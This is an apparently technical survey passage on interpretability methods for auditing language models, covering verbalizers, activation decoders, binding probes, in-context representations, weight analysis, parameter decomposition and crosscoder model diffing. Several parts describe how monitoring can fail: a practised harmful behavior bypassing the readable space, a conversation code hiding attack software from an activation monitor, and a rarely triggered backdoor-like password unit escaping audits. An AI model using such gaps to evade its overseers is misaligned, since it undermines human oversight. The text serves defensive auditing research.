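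The results do not divide neatly by difficulty or subject. The exam questions and the trivia questions both test factual knowledge, but only the exam questions offer a choice of answers. Gurnee and colleagues describe the tasks that survive as automatic, and suggest that independence from the J-space could define automatic processing in a language model. Automatic processing would then bypass the J-space by definition, so calling a task automatic could not help an auditor predict whether it will bypass the J-space. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict this for an arbitrary task.

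A word direction can also have different functions at different depths. In one experiment, the model read a passage about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower, and had to name either the country the passage implied or a different one. Removing the direction for "France" from the late middle layers made the model less likely to say "France" in both cases. Across a range of such passages, removing the implied word's direction from earlier layers hardly affected the model's ability to name that word, but made the model about five times as likely to say it when it was supposed to name something else. An auditor who tested only whether the model could name the implied word would have missed this second effect.

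### Limits of a list of words

The lens has one direction per token, so it can identify only concepts that are single tokens. "Blackmail" appears as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, they collected passages where it would come next, averaged the model's activations just before it, and adjusted the resulting vector to distinguish it from those of other words. Swapping the vector for Tchaikovsky with the one for Beethoven changed the model's answer about the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German. But the extension sometimes skips ahead to the final answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose the words in advance.

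A list of concepts also omits the relations between them, which is the problem Chalmers raised with *kill* and *humans*. A list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" might mean that the model is representing the fact that spiders have eight legs, or that it is comparing a spider with something else that has eight legs.

Readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues do not know whether those layers contain nothing that the model could put into words, or whether the average is too crude to work that far from the final layer. Some readings from later layers also make no sense. The researchers also do not know what mechanism causes a concept to enter the J-space, so they cannot say how to make a hidden one appear there.

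They consider the lens useful but not sufficient for checking models. They warn that a harmful behavior could become so well practised that it bypasses the J-space, as line-breaking does.

### Natural language autoencoders

Sentences can express relations that a list of words cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two language models to work as a pair. The first, the verbalizer, receives one activation from the model under study in place of a word in its prompt, and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to reproduce the activation. Training minimises

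average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the verbalizer's text and R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for text that leads to a smaller error.

Both start as copies of the model under study. An untrained verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The researchers therefore first train it to imitate Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage the pair typically explains 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and full training raises this to between 60 and 80%.

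The training objective does not require the text to be true, or even readable. The two models could develop a private code, or the verbalizer could copy the original prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of a code, since paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French made reconstruction only slightly worse. The verbalizer sometimes quotes the prompt, but it writes fewer than 500 tokens, so it cannot copy a long prompt in full.

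It also invents details. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. False statements about the prompt were common and did not become rarer with training. Broad themes were more reliable than names and quotations, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more often true. On average, deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but this is a poor test of any single statement. All these checks concern the prompt, which researchers can read for themselves, so they give only indirect support to statements about what the model is planning or suspects.

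Interventions provide better evidence. At the end of a couplet's first line, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete the rhyme with "rabbit", and the verbalizer's text mentioned rabbits. The researchers changed the text to refer to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. When the added vector was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some verses were garbled.

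In another test, the model's instructions offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text made odd answers more common. This is more informative than the rabbit result because the edit did not mention the answer it produced. However, the behavior was sensitive to small changes in the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

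Even perfect reconstruction would not show that everything in the text was present in the activation. Suppose an activation represents Paris, and the verbalizer writes "the capital of France". The reconstructor can map that phrase back to Paris and recover the activation exactly, although the model under study may not have been representing France or capitals at all. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that the verbalizer could infer things that are not in the activation.

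### Decoders and what they already know

Other decoders answer specific questions about an activation, such as which language a text is in, so an auditor can ask about a particular concern. LIT is a language model that researchers train on activations paired with questions and known answers. Patchscopes usually needs no training and inserts an activation into a prompt such as "The name of the city is". But when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own question-answering decoders, rewording a question could shift the scores by about 10%, and the decoders gave confident but made-up reasons for a model's behavior. Such answers are harder to spot because the question itself suggests what a plausible answer would be.

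*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether decoders need the activations. It compared LIT and Patchscopes with the same language model given only the original prompt and the question. If the decoders were conveying information found only in the activations, they should have done better. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

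| Test | Prompt only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts, average of six kinds | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Invented people, with a country that fits the name | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| Invented people, with countries shuffled | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| Invented people with invented attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the first test, a decoder could succeed by working out the prompt's contents and answering from general knowledge. Li and colleagues showed that the activations contain enough information for this. They trained a separate model to reconstruct prompts from activations, then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. The average score was again 64%.

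For the other tests, they trained the model under study on biographies of people who did not exist, so that it had learned facts the decoders had not. LIT did well when a person's country could be guessed from the name, and almost always failed when the countries were shuffled. After the shuffle, its answers matched the original, stereotypical facts better than the ones the model had learned. The researchers also tried the reverse, using a decoder that had learned the invented facts to read a model that had not. LIT still gave the "correct" favourite food 45% of the time.

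The zeros in the last row are weaker evidence than they look. The decoders would have had to produce invented names they had never seen, and the facts may not have been readable from the activations. In a related test with at most ten possible answers to each question, a linear probe was right only 18 to 38% of the time. So a decoder that found nothing may have read the activation correctly, even though the model knew the fact. The shuffled and reversed tests are stronger evidence, because in both the decoders gave answers that fitted their own knowledge. Both tests used only decoders of about 8 billion parameters, and larger ones might behave differently.

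Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) offer a partial reply in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*. They trained several models to describe what activates individual features of Llama 3.1 8B. Each model received only the feature's direction, so it had no prompt to reconstruct. Descriptions by a copy of Llama 3.1 8B scored 76 out of 100 for similarity to reference descriptions. Qwen3-8B, from a different family, scored 70, and reusing the description of the most similar known feature scored 59. The gap between the two models was wider when they described whole activations. On a different measure, Llama 3.1 8B scored 50 and Qwen3-8B scored 21.

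These decoders clearly used the vectors they received. But Llama 3 8B, a close relative, did about as well as the copy, which suggests that the advantage comes more from having similar activations than from any special self-knowledge. The experiment also does not test whether a decoder that has learned a fact will wrongly attribute it to a model that has not.

The same objection applies to natural language autoencoders. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with access to the full prompt would probably do well on all five of their main accuracy tests. The verbalizer also starts as a copy of the model under study, so it inherits that model's knowledge. In one of their audit exercises, its output included a hidden belief that appeared nowhere in the verbalizer's own training text. The belief may have been active in the model on that prompt, or the verbalizer may have supplied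 it from the weights they share. In the second case, the auditor would have learned something true about the model's latent knowledge but nothing about what the model was representing at the time.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compare their method with asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether the conversation so far was a test. The model might answer dishonestly. It might also reread the conversation and reach a conclusion it had not reached earlier, in which case its answer would show what it could represent after rereading rather than what it represented at the time. A verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less to reason from, but it may still fill gaps with its own knowledge.

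Li and colleagues suggest testing decoders on questions that the decoder and the model under study would answer differently. If the decoder switches to the studied model's answer when given that model's activations, this would be evidence that it is using the activations and not relying on information stored in its own weights.

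## Representations built from context and from other representations

A language model can represent many more things than it has features, because features combine. Suppose a model has features for three colors (red, green and blue) and three shapes (circle, square and triangle). It can represent nine colored shapes with these six features. For example, it represents a green triangle by activating "green" and "triangle" together. In general, if objects have m properties and each property has n possible values, mn features can represent nᵐ kinds of object.

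| Properties | Values of each | Features | Kinds of object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 10 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 10 billion |

An auditor's complete list of the 100 features in the last row would include none of their ten billion combinations. These counts are upper limits because interference restricts how many features can be active at once, and a combination has no effect unless later layers respond to it.

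A larger dictionary can be more confusing. A sparse autoencoder with nine entries could give each colored shape its own entry, and the sparsity penalty favors this, just as it favored "French cooking" over separate entries for language and topic. Going from six entries to nine would then look like discovering new features, even though the model could already represent all nine shapes. If the dictionary's training text never mentioned a green triangle, the auditor would find entries for only eight shapes and might wrongly conclude that the model could not represent the ninth.

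### Binding properties to objects

A sum of feature directions does not record which features belong to which object. "A red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle" involve the same four features, so their directions add up to the same vector. Researchers call the problem of keeping track of these pairings the binding problem. A transformer keeps a separate stream for each token, which helps, but it still has to find the right color to answer a question about the square.

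Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied it with prompts that describe where two people live. In one example, Alice's home is "the capital city of France" and Bob's is "the capital city of Thailand". Asked which city Bob lives in, a model should answer "Bangkok". They proposed that the model tags the two members of each pair with matching vectors:

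activation at the k-th name = f(name) + b(k)

activation at the k-th country = g(country) + c(k)

Here f and g give the vectors for the name and the country themselves, and b(k) and c(k) are the tags for pair k. To answer a question about Bob, the model looks up the country whose tag matches his.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over 500 samples. They added this difference to the activation for France and subtracted it from the activation for Thailand to swap the countries' tags. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table shows how often LLaMA 30B still gave the answer that matched the original text. Because they scored only the answers that fit the prompt, guessing would give about 50%.

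| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries | 0% | 3% |
| Names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

Exchanging both sets of tags restored the original pairs, and accuracy recovered. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags also worked across tasks. With three pairs in the prompt, tags from a task about colored shapes gave 71% accuracy on the question about capitals, compared with 88% for the capitals task's own tags and 31% for random vectors.

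Models do not always use this mechanism. Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task for which the model used a different one. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), which covered nine models and ten tasks, found that retrieving an item by its place in a list becomes unreliable in the middle of a long list. Models then rely more on other signals, such as the name bound to the item. Whichever mechanism a model uses, it puts together a fact like "Bob lives in Thailand" from parts as it reads, so it does not need a stored feature for that fact.

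Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, used binding to decode whole statements. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", their probes identify the names and occupations in the activations and pair them up, producing WorksAs(Greg, nurse) and WorksAs(Laura, physicist). This partly answers Chalmers's objection that a set of active concepts does not determine a proposition. Although trained on simple templates, the probes also worked on short stories and on Spanish translations.

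The decoded statements matched the prompt in three settings where the models' answers did not: prompt injections, backdoor attacks and gender bias. For example, a biased model might say that Laura is the nurse while its activations still pair her with "physicist". But the probes cover only a fixed set of properties, so an auditor has to decide in advance what kinds of statement to look for.

A model may also never form a complete representation of a situation. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used prompts about seven boxes whose contents change. Probing Llama 3.1 70B showed that the activations at the final token did not consistently encode the contents of all the boxes. A model without a complete representation can still answer a question about the fifth box, because it can attend to the relevant sentences once the question names that box. An auditor may therefore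 find no record of the fifth box's contents only because the prompt has not asked about them.

### Words on a grid

Binding connects things that the model already has features for. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR* (in-context learning of representations), tested whether a model can build an entirely new structure from a prompt. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid. They then moved repeatedly from one word to a random neighbour above, below or beside it, and gave Llama 3.1 8B the resulting list of words. The model, which never saw the grid, had to predict the next word. They measured its accuracy as the total probability it gave to the current word's neighbours.

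To see how the model arranged the words internally, Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations over recent tokens and projected the 16 averages onto the two directions in which they varied most. After 1,400 tokens, the projection at layer 26 of 32 looked like the grid. They also measured how well the activations matched the grid with a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = sum of ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖² over all neighbouring pairs of words i and j

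The energy is low when neighbours have similar activations. Suppose "apple", "car" and "bird" form a line in that order. If their activations lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a scale, the energy is 1 + 1 = 2. If "car" and "bird" swapped places on the scale, the energy would be 4 + 1 = 5.

As the prompt grew longer, the energy fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards accuracy began to rise quickly. Larger grids needed longer prompts. The pattern was similar for rings and hexagonal grids, and for four other models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The weights were the same throughout, so whether the representations formed a grid depended on how much of the walk the prompt contained.

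Park and colleagues then linked the days of the week, which models normally arrange in a circle, in a scrambled order. The usual circle still occupied the two strongest directions, but a circle in the new order appeared in the third and fourth. With enough context, the model followed the new order. An auditor who plotted only the two strongest directions would have missed the new circle.

The layout seems to somewhat influence the predictions. When the researchers moved the current word's activation along only two directions to another word's place on the grid, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of that other word 57% of the time, compared with 17% without the move.

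### The layout as a by-product

*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* argues that the model does not need the grid to succeed. An induction circuit combines two kinds of attention head. Previous-token heads copy information about each word to the next position. Induction heads use this information to find what followed the current word earlier in the text. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier, the circuit predicts "bird" when "apple" appears again. In a walk on a grid, every word is a neighbour of the one before, so this copying always gives a valid answer.

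Removing the 32 strongest induction heads, out of 1,024 heads, reduced accuracy from about 90% to 40% but left the grid layout intact. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads reduced accuracy to about 30% and disrupted the layout. Removing 32 random heads left accuracy at about 85%. Previous-token heads may create the layout as a side effect of mixing each word's activation with a neighbour's. In a toy model with 16 random vectors, adding the average of its neighbours to each vector was enough to produce a grid.

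This account explains the accuracy better than it explains the layout. Previous-token heads are active from the start of the prompt, but the grid becomes clear only after many tokens. Jack Ransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the directions that contain the layout and concluded that they do contribute to the predictions.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) argue that models both copy and infer structure. They mixed walks from a grid with walks from a ring made of the same 16 words. With equal amounts of each, Llama 3.1 8B's activations contained both layouts in separate directions, whereas they would expect a single blend from pure copying. In another experiment, they copied the last activation from a grid prompt into a ring prompt, which switched the model's preference almost completely to grid neighbours. But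 by the late layers that activation may already contain the predicted words, so the switch is weak evidence about the grid as a whole. They also tried adding a single direction, the average difference between grid and ring activations. This is a better test because the direction carries less detail about particular words. It produced 45% of the switch, and random directions produced almost none.

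### Putting a new structure to use

A model that represents the grid may still be unable to use that representation for anything except continuing the walk. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three Gemma 3 models and OLMo 2 13B. The models usually predicted a valid next word when they continued the walk directly. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn, although their activations represented the grid's layout about equally well in both cases.

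In a harder task, the prompt gave the walk and then pairs of words. The second word in each pair was in the same position relative to the first, such as two places below it on the grid, and the model had to complete a new pair. On the four-by-four grid, the models scored only about 40%. Some scored above 75% when the prompt listed every word's coordinates, so the low scores were not entirely due to models failing to understand the rule. Lepori and colleagues call a representation that is present but unused "inert".

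A different prompt can make such a representation useful. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, gave models up to 32 worked examples before the real question. Each example had its own walk, with the words in new places, and its own solved pairs. Accuracy rose in nine models from seven families. In the Qwen3 models they studied most closely, probes recovered the layout equally well with and without the examples, but erasing it harmed performance more when the examples were present. The examples apparently led the models to use information they already had, although Matsutani and colleagues note that part of the improvement came from shortcuts such as ruling out candidates.

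The examples also moved the layout to different directions in the activations. A probe trained on prompts with examples failed to read the layout from prompts without examples, although a probe trained on prompts without examples succeeded. An auditor who reuses a probe on a new kind of prompt could therefore conclude that a representation is missing when it has only moved.

Sometimes a model can build a representation from a rule alone, without examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) stated a new order for the days of the week, then compared the distances between the days' activations with the distances between the days in the new order and in the usual one. A score of 1 means that the two sets of distances rank identically. In Gemma 4 31B, the new order scored 0.87 and the usual one −0.03. When the rule instead arranged the days as a family tree, the activations grouped them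 by generation.

The new order also affected the answers. When David and Fomin replaced one day's activation with another's, the model gave the day that came after the replacement in the new order. Smaller models were less reliable, and Qwen 3.5 9B largely kept to the usual order. Even in the large model, activations at the word for the day followed the usual order, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. This may partly explain why Park and colleagues, who averaged activations at the words themselves, found that the usual circle dominated.

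### Combining facts without writing

A model needs successive layers to build a representation from other representations, and it has a fixed number of them. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it has to identify Texas early enough for a later layer to look up Austin. If the layer that could look up Austin comes before the one that identifies Texas, the model may know both facts and still fail to combine them. A longer prompt does not remove this limit, because information can move between tokens but never back to an earlier layer. The limit no longer applies once the model has written "Texas", because the word then becomes input and passes through every layer.

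The earlier experiments with Dallas and with the animal that spins webs show that models can complete two steps before they write anything. The question about Bob may require only one step, because the phrase "the capital city of Thailand" may lead the model to retrieve Bangkok before it reaches the question. Otherwise the model would need two steps, matching Bob with Thailand and recalling that its capital is Bangkok. An auditor who wants to know how many steps a model can take in one pass should therefore give the facts in a form that does not prompt it to combine them early.

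A test without written reasoning can also underestimate what a model can do in one pass. Matsutani and colleagues scored the models' immediate choice of word, so the gains from worked examples came without the models writing out any steps. The examples changed only the text before the final question, not the weights.

Written reasoning does not always help either. Lepori and colleagues gave their word-pair task to four 2025 models that write out their reasoning before answering (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash). These models did better than the open models when the words lay on a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. When the researchers removed the written reasoning from the Gemini models, Pro consistently did worse, while Flash sometimes did much better. Both Gemini models solved the task almost perfectly when the prompt described the grid, so their main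 difficulty was working out or using the layout. For a task like this, an auditor needs to test a model both with and without written reasoning, since either condition alone could hide an ability.

### How prompts limit an inspection

The seven days of the week can be ordered in 5,040 ways, but an auditor who examines a model on ordinary text will see only the usual order. A scrambled order is not among the model's active features until a prompt describes it. This is true whether the model builds each new order from scratch or reshapes the usual one, and David and Fomin do not claim to know which it does.

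A user could exploit this by agreeing with the model on a code in which "basil" means a piece of attack software and "stir" means installing it. These meanings would exist only in that conversation. If the code behaved like the reordered week, the activations at the word "basil" might still indicate a herb, with the new meaning appearing a few words later. A monitor that checked only the activations at that word would then classify the conversation as being about cooking.

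Auditors can reduce the risk by stating new rules in the prompts, adding worked examples, lengthening the context, reading the activations at several positions, and retraining their probes for each kind of prompt. In the experiments above, each of these changes revealed a structure or made a model use one. But auditors can't try every possible prompt, because the elements of a prompt can combine in too many ways, just as 100 features can combine to describe ten billion objects. A catalogue of active features therefore covers only what the model built in response to the prompts in the audit.

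## Looking for dormant mechanisms in the weights

An ability that no prompt has triggered may leave no trace in the activations, but the weights that support it are always present. Some researchers therefore analyze the weights directly. This can reveal mechanisms that a catalogue of active features would miss, although most such methods still rely on activations at some stage.

### A unit that fires once in a million inputs

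Suppose a small network receives 20 bits, each of which is on or off at random, independently of the others. One of its units computes

u = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀ − 19)

When all 20 bits are on, the sum is 20 and u is 1. Otherwise, the sum is at most 19 and u is 0. The unit therefore fires on one of the 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible inputs, and the network then outputs a secret password.

An auditor who catalogues the active features on 1,000 random inputs sees this unit fire with probability

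1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00095

The catalogue misses the unit more than 99.9% of the time. Even with a million inputs, the chance of seeing it fire is only about 61%. But the weights include a row of twenty 1s and a threshold of 19. Anyone who reads them can work out that the unit fires only when all twenty bits are on, and can then run the network on that input.

This is easy only because each weight applies to an input with a known meaning. In a language model, most weights apply to unlabeled directions in the residual stream, so the auditor has to find out what those directions represent.

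### Translating weights into words

Some directions do have labels, because the model's first and last steps link vectors to the tokens in its vocabulary. In work published in 2021 and 2022, Mor Geva and colleagues used the vocabulary to interpret individual weight vectors in this way:

1. Take the vector that a unit adds to the residual stream when it is active.
2. Multiply it by the matrix that the model's last step uses to score tokens.
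3. Sort the tokens by score. Those at the top are the ones the unit most directly promotes.

A similar calculation shows what a unit responds to, without the auditor having to find a text that activates it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, take the vector that a transcoder feature uses to read the stream and compute its dot product with every token's starting vector. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". All are parts of European surnames, so the feature probably responds to surnames, mainly Polish ones.

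Both calculations cover only direct effects. A unit in a late layer reads a residual stream that many earlier layers have changed, and it may write a vector for later layers to use rather than for the output. Its list of words can then be meaningless even if the unit is important.

### Connections that do not depend on the input

In an attribution graph, one feature's influence on another is its strength on the prompt multiplied by a fixed weight. Dunefsky and colleagues show that, for transcoder features at the same token, the weight of the direct connection is

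w = d_s · e_t

where d_s is the vector that the earlier feature writes and e_t is the vector that the later feature reads with. If d_s is (0.6, 0.8) and e_t is (1, 2), w is 2.2, even on a prompt where the earlier feature is off. An auditor can therefore list the features that would help to activate a "computer attack" feature, even if none of them has been active on any prompt so far.

Autoencoder features on either side of an MLP layer have no such fixed connection. The signal between them passes through neurons that may be on for one prompt and off for the next, so the result of an experiment on one prompt may not hold for another. Transcoders avoid this problem by replacing the MLP layer. Connections through attention still depend partly on the prompt, because the prompt affects how strongly an attention head attends to each token, even though the weights determine what the head would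 carry from one token to another.

Like an autoencoder, a transcoder can lack a feature that is never active on its training data, so an auditor could calculate every connection in its dictionary and still not find the password unit.

### Connections that are only noise

Features in superposition overlap, so two unrelated features usually have a nonzero dot product, and therefore a connection. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls these accidental connections interference weights. Avoiding them was the main reason the team studied attribution graphs, which are limited to single prompts, instead of the weights as a whole.

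*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives clear examples from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The model could complete "ACETYLCHOLINE" by predicting "E" after the token "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" went to "utions", which never followed "IN" in the training text. Other parts of the model outweighed this connection, so it had little effect.

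Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate useful connections from noise. A connection's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities, on average over the training text. Its helpfulness is how much the prediction error rises when they remove it. The connection to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from "IN", and it was harmful. Large weights are not always misleading. A feature for Chinese text had its largest weights on the Chinese full stop and on the bytes that begin Chinese characters, and these connections were helpful.

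The researchers wrote the small model out as 331 million connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Removing the least effective 70% raised the prediction error, which was about 3.3 in total, by only about 0.01. Tens of millions of helpful connections remained, far too many for a person to read.

The more serious problem for an auditor is that a dormant mechanism is also ineffective on ordinary text. The password unit would have an effectiveness of exactly zero on any sample that did not trigger it, so a filter for noise would remove it too. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together across millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues say they had earlier suggested, without further evidence, that these connections were interference. Most probably are, but a rare mechanism would look the same by this measure. An auditor who suspects one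 would have to construct an input that activates it.

### Splitting the weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights rather than from features, and tries to split them into components that are each responsible for a small part of what the model does. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced the idea with a hypothetical component that stores the fact that the sky is blue. Removing it should change the output when the model uses this fact, but not otherwise.

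Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, treats all the weights as one long vector, θ, and looks for components P₁ to P_C that add up to it. For each input x, the method estimates from gradients how much each component matters to the output. It then adds up only the k most important ones to make a reduced set of weights, κ(x). Training minimises a weighted combination of three losses:

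faithfulness = mean squared difference between θ and P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

minimality = D(f(x | θ), f(x | κ(x)))

simplicity = sum of |λ|ᵖ over the singular values λ of the active components' matrices

Here f(x | θ) is the network's output with weights θ, and D measures how much two outputs differ. The singular values measure how strongly a matrix acts along each of its independent directions. With p between 0 and 1, the last loss favors components that use few directions in few layers.

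The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but each component takes up as much memory as the whole network, and researchers have to choose k in advance. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed both problems. They split each weight matrix into pieces of the simplest kind, each of which reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u:

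W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_Cv_Cᵀ

Instead of selecting the top k, they train small networks to predict each piece's causal importance on each input, g, from 0 (removable) to 1 (needed). They then multiply the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 stays at full strength, while a piece with g = 0 can end up at any strength from zero to full. The full objective is

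L = faithfulness + β₁R + β₂R_layer + β₃ × (sum of gᵖ over all pieces)

R is the difference between the original output and the output with these random reductions. R_layer is the average difference when only one layer at a time has these reductions, and including it makes training less noisy. The last term pushes the predicted importances towards zero, so a piece should score highly only if the network needs it. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey tested this method on toy models too.

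### Reaching larger models

Random reductions rarely include the worst possible combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added a search for combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal changes the output most. This search makes it harder for an uninformative decomposition to pass. Without it, one could invent a separate component for every training input, designed to reproduce the right output on that input alone. The components would fit the data perfectly but reveal nothing about how the model works.

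Adversarial parameter decomposition split a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 were in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token. The results held up only against a weak search. The output's KL divergence from the original was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, but 40 after 320 steps. Some pieces that the method had marked as unimportant could therefore change the output drastically in combination.

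In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) decomposed a larger model by targeting only the mechanisms that process chosen inputs. One experiment used a 12-layer model and two lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completed with "np" and "pd". The method found 248 pieces, and when the researchers swapped the output directions of two pairs, the model completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np", while its predictions on most other text barely changed. The method was not trained to find pieces that could be rewired in this way, so the result is good evidence that it had found where the model stored these completions.

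Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, pair each weight component with a feature in the activations, so that the component is active only when the feature is. They evaluated the components by giving a language model four texts that activated one component and a fifth that activated another, and asking it to pick the odd one out. For a weight matrix in Qwen-3-8B, the judging model was right 57% of the time. With components from the adversarial method, it was right 22% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing.

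| Method | Source | Largest model | What it decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution-based | Braun and colleagues | Toy networks | All weight matrices |
| Stochastic | Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) | Toy networks | All weight matrices |
| Adversarial | Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) | 4 layers, 67 million parameters | All 24 matrices between the input and output vocabularies |
| Targeted | Vigouroux and Sharkey | 12 layers, 85 million parameters outside the vocabulary | Mechanisms for two lines of code |
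| Activation-supported | Cao and colleagues | Qwen-3-8B | One matrix |

Cao and colleagues also decomposed all 72 matrices of GPT-2 small. Nobody in these studies has decomposed an entire model with billions of parameters.

### Where the password unit would end up

All these methods use data to decide how to divide the weights. Suppose the password unit never fires on that data. Cao and colleagues' method could leave the unit out altogether, because it only requires the components to reproduce a matrix's outputs on the data. In the other methods, the components, plus a remainder in some cases, must add up to the original weights, so the unit's weights have to appear somewhere. But nothing in the training separates them from other unused weights, so the decomposition would not identify the unit.

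An auditor might overlook the password unit even with a perfect decomposition. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) counted a piece as alive if its average importance was above 0.000001. A piece that contained only the password unit, with an importance of 1 whenever the unit fired and 0 otherwise, would average 0.00000095, just below the threshold. The auditor would discard it along with thousands of dead pieces.

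The targeted method puts everything that is inactive on the chosen inputs into a single remainder. An auditor who suspects a particular trigger can include it in those inputs, but the method does not help find triggers the auditor doesn't suspect. Vigouroux and Sharkey also warn that when a model has several mechanisms for the same task, the decomposition may keep only some of them and leave the others in the remainder. An auditor who removed only the mechanisms that were kept might wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability.

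### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Looking for what fine-tuning changed can be easier than interpreting a whole model. The simplest method is to run the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and subtract their activations. If the difference points in a consistent direction, that direction may reflect what the model learned.

A crosscoder extends this idea to a whole dictionary. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but each entry has one strength, fᵢ, and two directions, aᵢ for the original model and bᵢ for the fine-tuned one:

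x̂_original = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ + … + f_Fa_F

x̂_tuned = f₁b₁ + f₂b₂ + … + f_Fb_F

If aᵢ's length is near zero and bᵢ's is not, fine-tuning appears to have added the feature. If neither length is near zero but bᵢ is longer, fine-tuning may have strengthened the feature.

*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tests a method that reserves part of the dictionary for features the two models do not share. The tests used ten model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a particular trait. One had learned to play Taboo, a game in which a player hints at a word without saying it. The method found a relevant feature for all ten, and the researchers checked each feature by steering the model with it. An earlier method succeeded on six, and two standard crosscoders succeeded on five and four. A real audit would be harder, because knowing the trait in advance makes the relevant feature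 easier to recognise.

Crosscoders can also make an old feature look new. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) traces this error to the sparsity penalty, which is typically

λ × (sum of fᵢ(‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖) over all entries)

Suppose both models represent French with a direction of length 1, at strength 1. A shared entry incurs a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. Two separate entries, one for each model, incur the same total penalty, λ(1 + 0) + λ(0 + 1) = 2λ. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared entry, and if it produces separate entries, an auditor might conclude that fine-tuning taught the model French. Training a probe for French on the original model would reveal the mistake.

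An auditor without an earlier version of a model can compare it with an unrelated model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, using 100 million pairs of activations. Such a comparison can reveal features that only one model has, but not an ability that both have and neither shows.

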